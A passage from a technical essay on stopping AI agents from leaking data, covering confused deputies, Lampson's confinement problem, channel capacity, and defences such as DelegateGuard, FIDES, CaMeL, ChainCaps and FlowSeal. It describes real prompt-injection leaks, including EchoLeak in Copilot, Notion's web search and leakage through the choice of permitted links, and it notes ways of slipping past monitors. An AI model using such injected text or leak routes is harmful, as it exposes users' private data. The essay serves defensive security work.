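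*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces part of the weakness to training, since developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C, in the NCSC's guidance on prompt injection, calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects the risk to remain. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. An agent that had read a client's email could then do only what the client could do, and so could not open the confidential report. This resembles Tymshare's switch of hats, except that the software lowers the authority without a request from the program. The drawback is that an assistant that has just read a stranger's message can do very little for its owner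 until it starts afresh.

The word "confused" covers two faults here. Miller remarks in Karp's discussion that the classical attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Hardy's compiler had no wrong information. It was supposed to write the debugging output with the user's authority but had no way to specify that. An agent can have this fault too, and capabilities would fix it. But an agent can also be talked into an action, and capabilities don't protect against that.

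Suppose the employee in the running example gives the agent one capability to read the confidential report, as background for the meeting, and another to write to the client. Both capabilities are proper, and the employee chose both resources. The agent may still put the report's contents into the email, because text it read led it to or because it misjudged what the client should receive. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Miller and colleagues treat their version of the compiler as safe provided that it uses each key for its intended purpose. A programmer can write each key's purpose into a compiler once, but an agent decides at every call what its permissions are for, and an ordinary capability to read a file does not record that the file was for background only.

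An agent with many capabilities also comes close to Leslie's table. If it chooses among them based on the text it has just read, whoever wrote that text is in effect choosing for it.

### Credentials for a single task

Developers can issue a credential for a single task and write the task's purpose into it. *Authorization Architectures* describes a failure that this would prevent. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. Text in one message asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service authenticates the caller by its valid credential and pays, with no way to detect that a stranger's message caused the call.

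Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a system of task credentials for agents that delegate work to one another. Each credential rests on a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p the purpose, L the labels of the data it may handle, O the operations it may perform and S the places it may send data. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether the grant has been revoked. Software outside the model checks every proposed action that moves data and blocks it unless the agent is h, the stated purpose falls within p, the data's labels are in L, the operation is in O, the destination is in S, and the grant and every grant above it are still active.

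An agent can delegate only permissions it already has. In one example, an agent summarising a confidential contract may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send data to the user or to internal systems. It hands the formatting to a second agent, which may only transform data and transmit it to the user. If the first agent tries to let the second send data to an outside address, the software rejects the grant before the second agent starts. Cancelling the first agent's task also cancels the second agent's credential. This matters because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns, delegates can keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

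The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, through 45 workflows that contained planted instructions and 45 harmless ones. With no restrictions, 38 of the attacked workflows leaked data. DelegateGuard reduced that to nine, and the agent still completed all 45 harmless tasks. The model is far weaker than current ones, so the leak rate without restrictions is a poor guide to how often a current agent would obey such instructions, but DelegateGuard's checks do not depend on the model.

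In a separate test with scripted agents, a fixed list of permitted destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard, with 20% of attacked workflows leaking under each. In ten other cases, DelegateGuard's credentials blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to act after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

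These results also depend on the original grant. When the researchers added a single outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the software correctly enforced a bad policy.

All nine leaks in the test with Qwen came from code review, where the agent's proper output is a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that checks of this kind cannot close such a gap. Take any permitted action that sends data to a place an outsider can observe. The check ignores the content and the amount of data, so it gives the same answer whether the message is harmless or contains a secret. It permits the harmless message, and therefore permits the other. The proof holds the labels fixed, so it applies to secrets whose labels the grant already includes, or to agents that can misreport labels. (A budget attached to the data would limit the amount, and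 so falls outside the proof.)

The researchers also tried a monitor that blocks any message containing the secret. Nothing leaked, but the monitor also stopped four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks were to deliver confidential material to someone entitled to it.

In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a thread that Miller started, Karp writes that the principle of least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right about the classical problem, since a deputy with few permissions can still use one of them on a resource that somebody else chose. The principle is still worth applying to agents because, if nobody can make a model immune to persuasion, a smaller set of permissions at least limits what a persuaded agent can do.

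In the running example, a grant for briefing the client could leave out the confidential report, but that would block as much legitimate work as a deny rule. If the grant includes both the report's label and the client's address, the agent can email the summary to the client, because DelegateGuard checks labels and destinations separately and so allows any permitted data to go to any permitted destination. The company could instead issue two grants, one that lets the report's contents go only to an internal folder and one that lets other material go to the client. The email would then fail the check, provided the summary kept the report's label when the agent paraphrased the report. DelegateGuard relies on other software to preserve labels through such rewriting.

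## Covert channels and ordinary outputs that carry data out

Checking where an agent sends data requires knowing which of its actions send data. An email obviously does, but a web search also sends its query to another company, and an application that displays a picture from a website has to request it from the site's server. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, written when many users shared one machine, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) drew up the first well-known list of such routes. He asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass what it learns to anyone except its caller.

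### The confinement problem

In Lampson's problem, a customer calls a service, a program owned by someone else, to process confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, so access control cannot withhold it, but the service may leak the data to its owner. If the service returns bad results, the customer can produce them as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

The simplest safe rule is total isolation, under which the service keeps no data between calls and never calls another program. Lampson rejects this as impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. A looser rule, transitivity, requires that any program a confined program calls also be confined, unless the customer trusts the called program not to leak the data or help with a leak.

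An agent with web search breaks the second rule, because the company that runs the agent cannot confine the search service or the websites it links to, and has no good reason to trust them all. An agent that saves notes for later sessions also breaks the requirement to remember nothing.

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds.

- A storage channel is a place where the service can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a temporary file.
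- A legitimate channel is an output that the service has to produce, such as the bill for its work. The owner must receive a copy, and the figures on it could encode some of the customer's data.
- A covert channel is one "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service affects the speed of the machine, and another program can observe the change.

Ordinary controls on reading and writing can block storage channels, once someone has found them all. For legitimate channels, such as the service's bill, and covert channels, such as its effect on the machine, Lampson proposes masking, which lets the customer decide what goes into the channel. The service's owner could publish its prices and let the customer calculate the bill, so that the service could only accept or refuse the job. To mask a covert channel, the operating system may have to slow the service down until its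 effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

An agent's outputs fit the same scheme.

| What the agent does | Kind of channel | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a file in a shared folder, or a note for a later session | Storage | Another program or person can read it later |
| Sends an email | Legitimate | The message is supposed to carry information to its recipient |
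| Sends a search query | Legitimate | The query is supposed to carry a question, but can carry more |
| Requests a web page or a picture | Legitimate | The address is supposed to identify the page, but can carry more |
| Makes a call at one moment and not another, or makes no call | Covert | Nobody intended the timing to carry information |

A search query resembles the bill in Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem", which a service can use to leak a customer's data because the service's owner must receive a copy. The agent likewise has a good reason to send the query, and the recipient has to see it, so the query is not a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

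### What "covert" came to mean

Later writers used the term more broadly. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. This definition includes storage channels. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, by the end of the 1990s storage and timing channels were both called "covert", and the misuse of a legitimate channel had come to be called "information hiding".

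Writers on agents have not settled on one usage either. Microsoft (2025) stays close to Lampson. It lists leaks through images, links and tool calls separately, and keeps "covert channel" for cases such as an agent that reveals one bit by calling or not calling a tool. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) uses "covert channel" for data hidden inside a permitted message and "side channel" for the timing, size and number of messages. Lampson would have called the first a legitimate channel and the second a covert one.

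An engineer who treats an agent's search queries as a covert channel may choose the wrong defence. Random delays can make the timing of an agent's calls almost useless to an observer, but they don't change the words in a search query. Protecting a legitimate channel requires controlling its contents. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) advises that if a program can release its user's data through ordinary requests, there is no point in studying how it might do so covertly. Many agents can already release data this way, for example by emailing a client whatever they like, so they don't need a covert channel.

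### Measuring a channel

If an observer can distinguish N outputs, one choice among them carries at most log₂ N bits. Whether to call a tool is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. A choice among 1,024 web pages carries at most ten bits, and ten such choices carry at most 100. Under noninterference, an outsider sees the same thing whatever the secrets are, so N = 1 and the capacity is zero.

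Free text can carry a lot of data because there are so many possible strings. There are 27¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so a single search query of that length can carry about 475 bits.

For a channel in continuous use, the National Computer Security Center recommends a method that Millen devised. Let N(t) be the number of different transmissions that take exactly time t. The capacity is

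C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit.

If the sender can transmit one of two signals each second, N(t) is 2ᵗ and the capacity is one bit per second. Real signals vary in duration, so the analyst times each one and solves for the growth of N(t). The calculation assumes that no other program is running and that the receiver makes no errors, so it gives the worst case. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, the method gave 47.63 bits per second for one channel and 0.512 for another.

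The Orange Book's guideline classifies covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It describes rates below 1 bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". For channels between 0.1 and 100 bits per second, it recommends that systems be able to record their use so that administrators can detect a serious leak. The National Computer Security Center later admitted that the 1 and 0.1 bits per second figures were "not justified based on any specific policy".

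A single threshold is weak because the time needed to leak a secret depends on its size. A 3,000-word summary has about 18,000 characters, or 144,000 bits at eight bits per character, and would take 40 hours to leak at 1 bit per second (compression would shorten this considerably). A 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Even the slower of the two Xenix channels, which is below the threshold, could leak the key in 500 seconds. If the key stays in use for a year, the channel would have to be slower than one bit every 34 hours to avoid leaking the whole key in that time.

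In its guide, the National Computer Security Center makes the same point with two examples. One system holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would release fewer than 20 images in an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection, which the center considers negligible. The other system generates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak such a key in under 11 minutes, so the center suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

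Bits per second is also an awkward unit for an agent, which may finish its run in a few minutes and send only a handful of messages. The guide covers a similar case, which it calls transient channels. These transfer a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist, so the total amount matters more than the rate.

### Three leaks through permitted outputs

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an image in Copilot's answer, which the user's application loaded automatically, carried data out. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published the flaw in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to *EchoLeak*, Copilot now also strips embedded images and certain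 links from incoming outside content.

A similar case in September 2025 involved new AI agents from the note-taking company Notion. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that researchers at CodeIntegrity showed the agents' web search tool could send private data to an outside server. Notion improved its detection of planted instructions and began requiring the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious link or one the model has written. Notion also lets administrators turn web search off, and acknowledges that no system stops every attack.

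Anthropic had anticipated this kind of leak in Claude's chat application. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a web search had returned, or that appeared in pages it had already fetched, so the model could not compose its own. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had nevertheless extracted a user's name, home city and employer. The agent leaked the data through its choice of which permitted links to open. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links in fetched pages.

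Each of the three leaks used requests that the product was designed to make, not a covert channel in Lampson's sense. In Claude's case, every request also obeyed a rule about permitted addresses. That rule made N much smaller for each request, but many small choices together still conveyed a name and an employer.

### Closing outputs

The most reliable way to stop data leaving through an output is to remove the output. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to give up. Removing it still means losing useful features, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* shows. This optional ChatGPT setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and downloading files for analysis, and it switches off deep research and agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing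 Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live request from the browser leaves the company's network, and most users do not need the setting.

Some routes stay open even then, because companies that manage their own workspaces can keep connected apps switched on. OpenAI advises them against letting an agent write in an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that no malicious outsider can see the effect. A write that an outsider can see is an example of Lampson's storage channel, in which the write itself looks harmless and the leak happens when somebody else reads the result. OpenAI also warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", so it does not guarantee that no data can leak.

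### Fixing destinations and contents

A list of approved websites controls only part of a request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the whole address requested, which can contain private data, and that many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list also produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

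OpenAI therefore checks the whole address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public, and ChatGPT can open any of these automatically. For any other address, the software either directs the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. This is close to masking, because the agent can no longer decide what an address contains. However, it can still choose which address to open, and a choice among N public addresses carries up to log₂ N bits.

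In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement but notes that this leak remains. He suggests reducing the number of useful choices by storing fetched pages for a few minutes or by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. He also warns that a good rule protects only the products whose developers apply it. Earlier versions of OpenAI's check were missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

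A list of known addresses does not help with search queries, because useful queries are often new. For searches in deep research, OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that detects when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The software then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the search. Microsoft applies a stricter version of this idea to email in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but only the user can send it.

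Human approval is almost exactly what Lampson called masking, because the caller decides what enters the channel. It would work well in the running example if the employee recognised the confidential material in the draft. Microsoft acknowledges that requiring approval makes the product less convenient.

### Limiting the rate and keeping records

For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity, which was less demanding than closing it. On shared computers, designers did this by adding delays or noise. The National Computer Security Center reports that randomising the clock visible to programs slowed one system by only 5% to 6%. Running extra programs to interfere with the signal could reduce a typical channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but also slowed legitimate work. A 75% reduction lengthens the four-minute leak of a 256-bit key to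 17 minutes.

Metere adapts this approach to agents. An agent that can send messages can always reveal one bit by sending or not sending, so Metere aims to make the remaining capacity small and to measure it. For each destination, software outside the model keeps a budget of suspect bits that refills at a fixed rate. The software estimates how much hidden data each message could hold and subtracts that amount from the budget. When the budget runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. It also rewrites messages into a standard form, and can have a second model rephrase them, to destroy anything hidden in the choice of words. Random delays reduce the capacity to hide data in message timing, but only a fixed sending schedule removes it.

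To test the system, Metere hid known data in messages by fifteen methods and measured how much a receiver could still recover. The receiver recovered nothing from every channel except one, which the software could only limit because removing it would have ruined the images that carried it. Because the test covered only these fifteen methods, its results are weaker than a calculated worst case, which covers every method an attacker might devise.

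The rephrasing would not help in the running example because it preserves a message's meaning, and the company wants to keep the summary's meaning secret. A separate stage of Metere's software blocks data marked as sensitive, but like DelegateGuard, it works only if the marks survive a paraphrase.

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on deterrence and later repair. It slows nothing down, and Notion already keeps complete records of what its agents do. According to the National Computer Security Center, however, auditors cannot always distinguish the use of a covert channel from innocent activity, and they can rarely tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. An auditor who checks the records at the end of the day will also be too late to stop a leak that took ten minutes. The company can replace a stolen key if it notices the theft, but it cannot take back a report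 that a client has already read.

### Whether a slow leak is acceptable

In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) rejected the idea that a low rate makes a leak tolerable. They doubted that many security officers cared only about how quickly data leaked, not whether it leaked at all. In their view, noise and delay only make a spy wait. In one of their examples, a spy can still get the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days through a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second.

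A slow covert channel may be tolerable if the data stops being secret before the leak is complete, or if stealing the data would cost more than it is worth. Covert channels also matter less where every user has clearance for all the data, or where experts have checked every program for hidden malicious code. Few agents could meet that last condition, because prompt injection can redirect an agent even when its software is sound.

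The Orange Book tolerated some slow channels because they were so deeply built into shared computers that removing them would have cost too much. Proctor and Neumann replied that designers should stop sharing processors between levels of secrecy. The simplest such system has a separate computer for each level, and people carry data between them by hand. They concede that this is often slow and inconvenient, and prefer a network of separate processors that share specially designed disks. According to Millen, nobody built their system, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the comfortable belief that it was impossible. He also reports that Bob Morris answered "Yes" when somebody at a workshop asked whether any malicious party had really tried to use covert channels.

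A company could separate its agents in the same way. One agent would read confidential reports and have no way to send data outside the company, and another would write to clients and never see the reports. The employee would copy suitable passages from one to the other, which would use up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

The tolerable rate for a covert channel depends on the data it could leak, as the National Computer Security Center concluded. A rate limit does little to protect keys, which are short enough to leak quickly even through a slow channel, so it is better to keep valuable ones away from the agent. Willison recommends that any keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. A rate limit protects a long document better, but not every fact in it. If a confidential report records whether a company intends to drop a client,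 one bit is enough to reveal the answer.

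## Tracking data from where it is read to where it is sent

DelegateGuard's task credentials and Metere's message filter can both stop an agent from emailing a confidential summary to a client, but only if the software still treats the summary as confidential after the agent has reworded the original. Information-flow control is the general method for tracking confidentiality through such changes. Software labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, works out a label for everything derived from that data, and blocks any transfer not permitted for data with those labels.

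### Denning's lattice

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning objected that access controls governed immediate access to a file but ignored where its contents might go next. She knew that Harrison and colleagues had proved it undecidable in general whether access rights could leak, and she looked for restrictions that would make security easy to decide.

In Denning's model, every object, such as a file or a variable, has a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The join of two classes, written A ⊔ B, is the class of anything computed from information in both. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and an object's class is a set of these record types. The join of {medical} and {financial} is {medical, financial}. A document that draws on medical and financial records may go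 into a file whose class includes both types, but not into a file for medical information alone.

Classes ordered in this way form a lattice. The join is always the lowest class that both originals may flow into, so a combination is never more restricted than it needs to be. When a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in an object b, the flow is secure if

class(a₁) ⊔ class(a₂) ⊔ … ⊔ class(aₙ) → class(b)

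If b has no fixed class, the software raises b's class until the condition is true.

The model also requires that if A may flow into B and B may flow into C, then A may flow into C. Denning showed that a sequence of operations is therefore secure whenever each operation in it is secure. Permission checks on single calls offer no such guarantee. A label makes up for this by carrying forward the one fact about earlier calls that a later check needs. Denning's guarantee is narrower than noninterference because it excludes covert channels, such as a program's effect on the machine's load.

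### The confidential report with labels

Labels for agents usually have two parts, confidentiality and integrity. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) expresses confidentiality as the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels then takes the intersection of their sets of readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Integrity is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that draws on untrusted data is itself untrusted.

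Suppose the company in the running example labels its confidential report trusted and readable only by staff. The employee's request starts out labeled trusted and public.

| Call | Label of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Staff only, trusted | Allowed, because the employee is on the staff |
| Write the summary to a file | Staff only, trusted (the join of the request and the report) | Allowed, and the file takes the same label |
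| Email the summary to the client | Staff only, trusted | Blocked, because the client is not on the staff |

If the agent had summarised a press release instead, the label would have been public and the email would have gone out. The company can therefore keep both permissions its staff need, whereas a deny rule would have removed one. The check also does not depend on why the agent is sending the email, so it stops an honest mistake as well as a prompt injection.

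The software has to store the label with the summary file. If it saves only the text in the working folder, a later run could read the summary as an unlabelled file and send it to anyone.

### FIDES

The summary is hard to label correctly because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the language model's input shaped a given sentence. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, assumes that every part of the input shaped every sentence. Its basic procedure has five steps.

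1. The conversation starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, which normally count as trusted and public.
2. Each tool result arrives with labels, either one for the whole result or one for each field. An email's sender address might be trusted, for example, while its body is untrusted.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation and changes the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the label of the result.
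4. The model reads the conversation and proposes a call. The call and all its arguments take the label of the whole conversation.
5. Before the tool runs, ordinary code compares these labels with the company's policy, and refuses the call if they break it.

The planner, the software that decides what happens at each turn, has its own label, which rises as the agent reads. Paraphrasing the report cannot remove the label, because everything the model writes after reading the report takes the report's label.

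Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, a call with real consequences may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. This stops an agent that has read a stranger's email from making a payment, much as the NCSC's rule for lowering a model's privileges does. Under the confidentiality policy, a call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

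The integrity policy can also work alone. A forbidden disclosure could then happen only in a trusted conversation, and Costa and colleagues say one can assume such a disclosure is intentional. This assumption would be wrong in the running example. The request and the report are both trusted, so the integrity policy would let the summary go to the client, and the company needs the confidentiality policy to stop it.

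In this basic form the planner's label never falls, so one untrusted email blocks consequential tool calls for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the model. When a tool result would raise the conversation's label, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents and checks their label. For example, an agent asked to send the user's three latest emails to a colleague on Slack can do so without its model reading them.

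Other tasks require a model to read the text. For these, FIDES lets the planner send questions about a variable to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label. The planner can also restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes, and the planner reads that answer. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner seeing its contents. A policy can allow the planner to read the yes-or-no answer, even though it comes from untrusted data, because it carries only one bit.

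### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model, but it fixes the agent's sequence of calls before the agent reads any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and their environment, and writes a short Python program. In the running example, the program might be:

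```
report = read_file("client_report")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_email(client, summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The planning model never receives the report, and the quarantined model that summarises it cannot call tools. If the program has branches, the contents of a file may determine which one runs, but they cannot add a call to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

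Hostile text could still corrupt the summary itself, so CaMeL also tracks the data. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted uses, and carries these tags from one step to the next. (CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but they are different from the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed.) Before each tool call, CaMeL compares the arguments' tags with the company's policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

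This second stage is necessary in the running example. The program does exactly what the employee asked, so control-flow integrity alone would not stop the email. CaMeL blocks the email only if the company has written a policy that covers the report.

Tags can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and showed that hostile text could pass from one agent into the next agent's instructions. The receiving agent trusted all of its instructions as it would a user's request. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the tags on the data.

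### ChainCaps and budgets of destinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches permitted destinations to the data itself, whereas DelegateGuard checks labels and destinations separately. Each value has a budget, the set of places it may still go. Each entry in the budget is an operation with a limit, such as writing files only in one folder or sending web requests only to one address.

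When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest budget the operator allows for anything the tool produces. Suppose the agent in the running example combines the confidential report with a press release, and the summarising tool adds no limits of its own.

- B(report) = {show to the employee, write to the working folder}
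- B(press release) = {show to the employee, write to the working folder, email the client}
- B(summary) = {show to the employee, write to the working folder}

The agent may save the summary or show it to the employee, but the software will block an email to the client. Reformatting or translating the summary doesn't unblock the email, because an intersection can only remove destinations. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the software allows a call without a special release, the call's destination was in the original budget of every source that contributed to the call.

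ChainCaps also argues that budgets are more compact than labels. Ten possible destinations give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of permitted destinations. A system with a single label for each value would need 1,024 labels to distinguish them, while a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries. This is a fair criticism of a simple scale from public to secret, but not of the sets of readers in FIDES, which also combine by intersection. ChainCaps's practical advantage is that its budgets can include destinations that are not people, such as a folder or a web address.

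ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its Model Context Protocol tools, so the company does not have to change the agent or the tools. The proxy cannot detect which parts of the conversation the model used, so, like FIDES, it treats anything the model writes as something that could depend on everything the model has read. It keeps one budget for the whole conversation, intersects it with the budget of each item the model reads, and applies the result to whatever the model writes.

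### AgentDojo and the results

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024 that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks (ordinary requests) and 36 injection tasks (an attacker's goals). Testers pair each user task with the injection tasks from the same setting. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), AgentDojo marks the places where hostile text may appear, such as an email from an unknown sender, and scores a run by comparing the final state of the simulated setting with the expected state. The scores show the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks the agent completes.

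Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent once it had labels and policy checks, but 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off. So the checks provide the security, and the hidden variables help recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of user tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at greater length, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

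AgentDojo supplies no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This makes the zero less impressive than it looks, because every attack entered through a field that already had the right label. A company has to decide which of its data an attacker might reach without knowing the attacks in advance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and in none with multi-CaMeL. They did not turn on any data policies, so these figures measure the benefit of fixed programs, not of tracking data. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

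*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. On newly generated cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but scored only 27.5% for usefulness. PromptArmor, which uses a model to screen text before the agent reads it, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and scored 90% for usefulness. On a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent, so those cases are no longer useful for comparing defences on such a model. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL runs much more slowly than prompts and filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

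Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks of their own, 56 with attacks and 26 harmless. They used GPT-5.1, Qwen 3.5 and three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4).

| System | Test and models | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 50% |
| CaMeL | New cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, a recent model | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
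| ChainCaps | Its designers' 82 tasks, five models | 25% to 68% | 0% to 4.8% | 96% to 100% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Jiang and colleagues, however, replayed recorded attacks through both ChainCaps and a simplified model of FIDES. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks and the FIDES model blocked 16.1%. The gap mainly shows that a single secrecy scale is too crude, because their model gave each value one secrecy label and left out FIDES's sets of readers.

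ChainCaps's results depend heavily on its manifests, in which an operator states where each tool's data comes from and where it may go. With manifests written by experts, the proxy blocked every attack in one test and let every harmless task finish. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and stopped half of the harmless tasks. The proxy adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds to a call, so the main burden of using ChainCaps is writing good manifests.

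### Labels that spread too far

The ordinary agent's fall from 84% to 42% shows the effect of label creep, where labels only rise. An agent that reads one confidential file in the morning may be unable to email a client about anything in the afternoon, although most of its messages have nothing to do with the file.

Hidden variables keep the label from rising only until the planner needs to read their contents. Costa and colleagues call a task "data dependent" if the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. In AgentDojo, only 5% of workspace tasks are data dependent, but the share is over 40% in both banking and Slack. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to block many of these tasks because the file's label does not separate the instructions the user wants from any that an attacker has added.

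The model's choices caused some of the losses. In one task, GPT-4o requested a list of Slack channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted list unnecessarily lowered the conversation's integrity. Costa and colleagues suggest making planners aware of labels and policies so they can choose steps that keep the label permissive.

A 2024 method by Siddiqui and others, described by Costa and colleagues, can also make the label more precise. It estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. The lower label is justified even if the estimate was poor, because the model does not see the other messages when it writes the new answer.

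ChainCaps can reset the conversation's budget when a new task begins. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, this reduced wrongful blocking from 45% to 20%. A reset is safe only if the agent also forgets what it has read, since any notes that stay in the conversation would lose their restrictions.

### Deciding to release data

Some confidential data has to be sent outside the company. The company may want the client to know the delivery dates in the report, for example, but a summary containing only those dates still inherits the report's confidentiality label. Somebody has to be able to lower that label, a step security researchers call declassification.

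ChainCaps uses signed tokens, each of which permits one particular call with data from particular sources and works only once. An agent therefore cannot use permission to send the delivery dates as permission to send the whole report later. FIDES can release answers of a restricted type, such as yes or no. Many small answers can add up to a large leak, so a policy that allows them also needs to limit their number.

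*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system designed for personal assistants that hold private records and receive requests from other people. FlowSeal labels the records using ownership data, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, code outside the model checks the recipient. The code allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the proposed message and the protected records that the agent may have drawn on to a separate model, the content checker, which answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

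The checker does not receive the conversation, so an outsider who persuades the agent does not automatically persuade the checker. The outsider could still influence the checker indirectly, because its input includes the message that the persuaded agent proposes to send.

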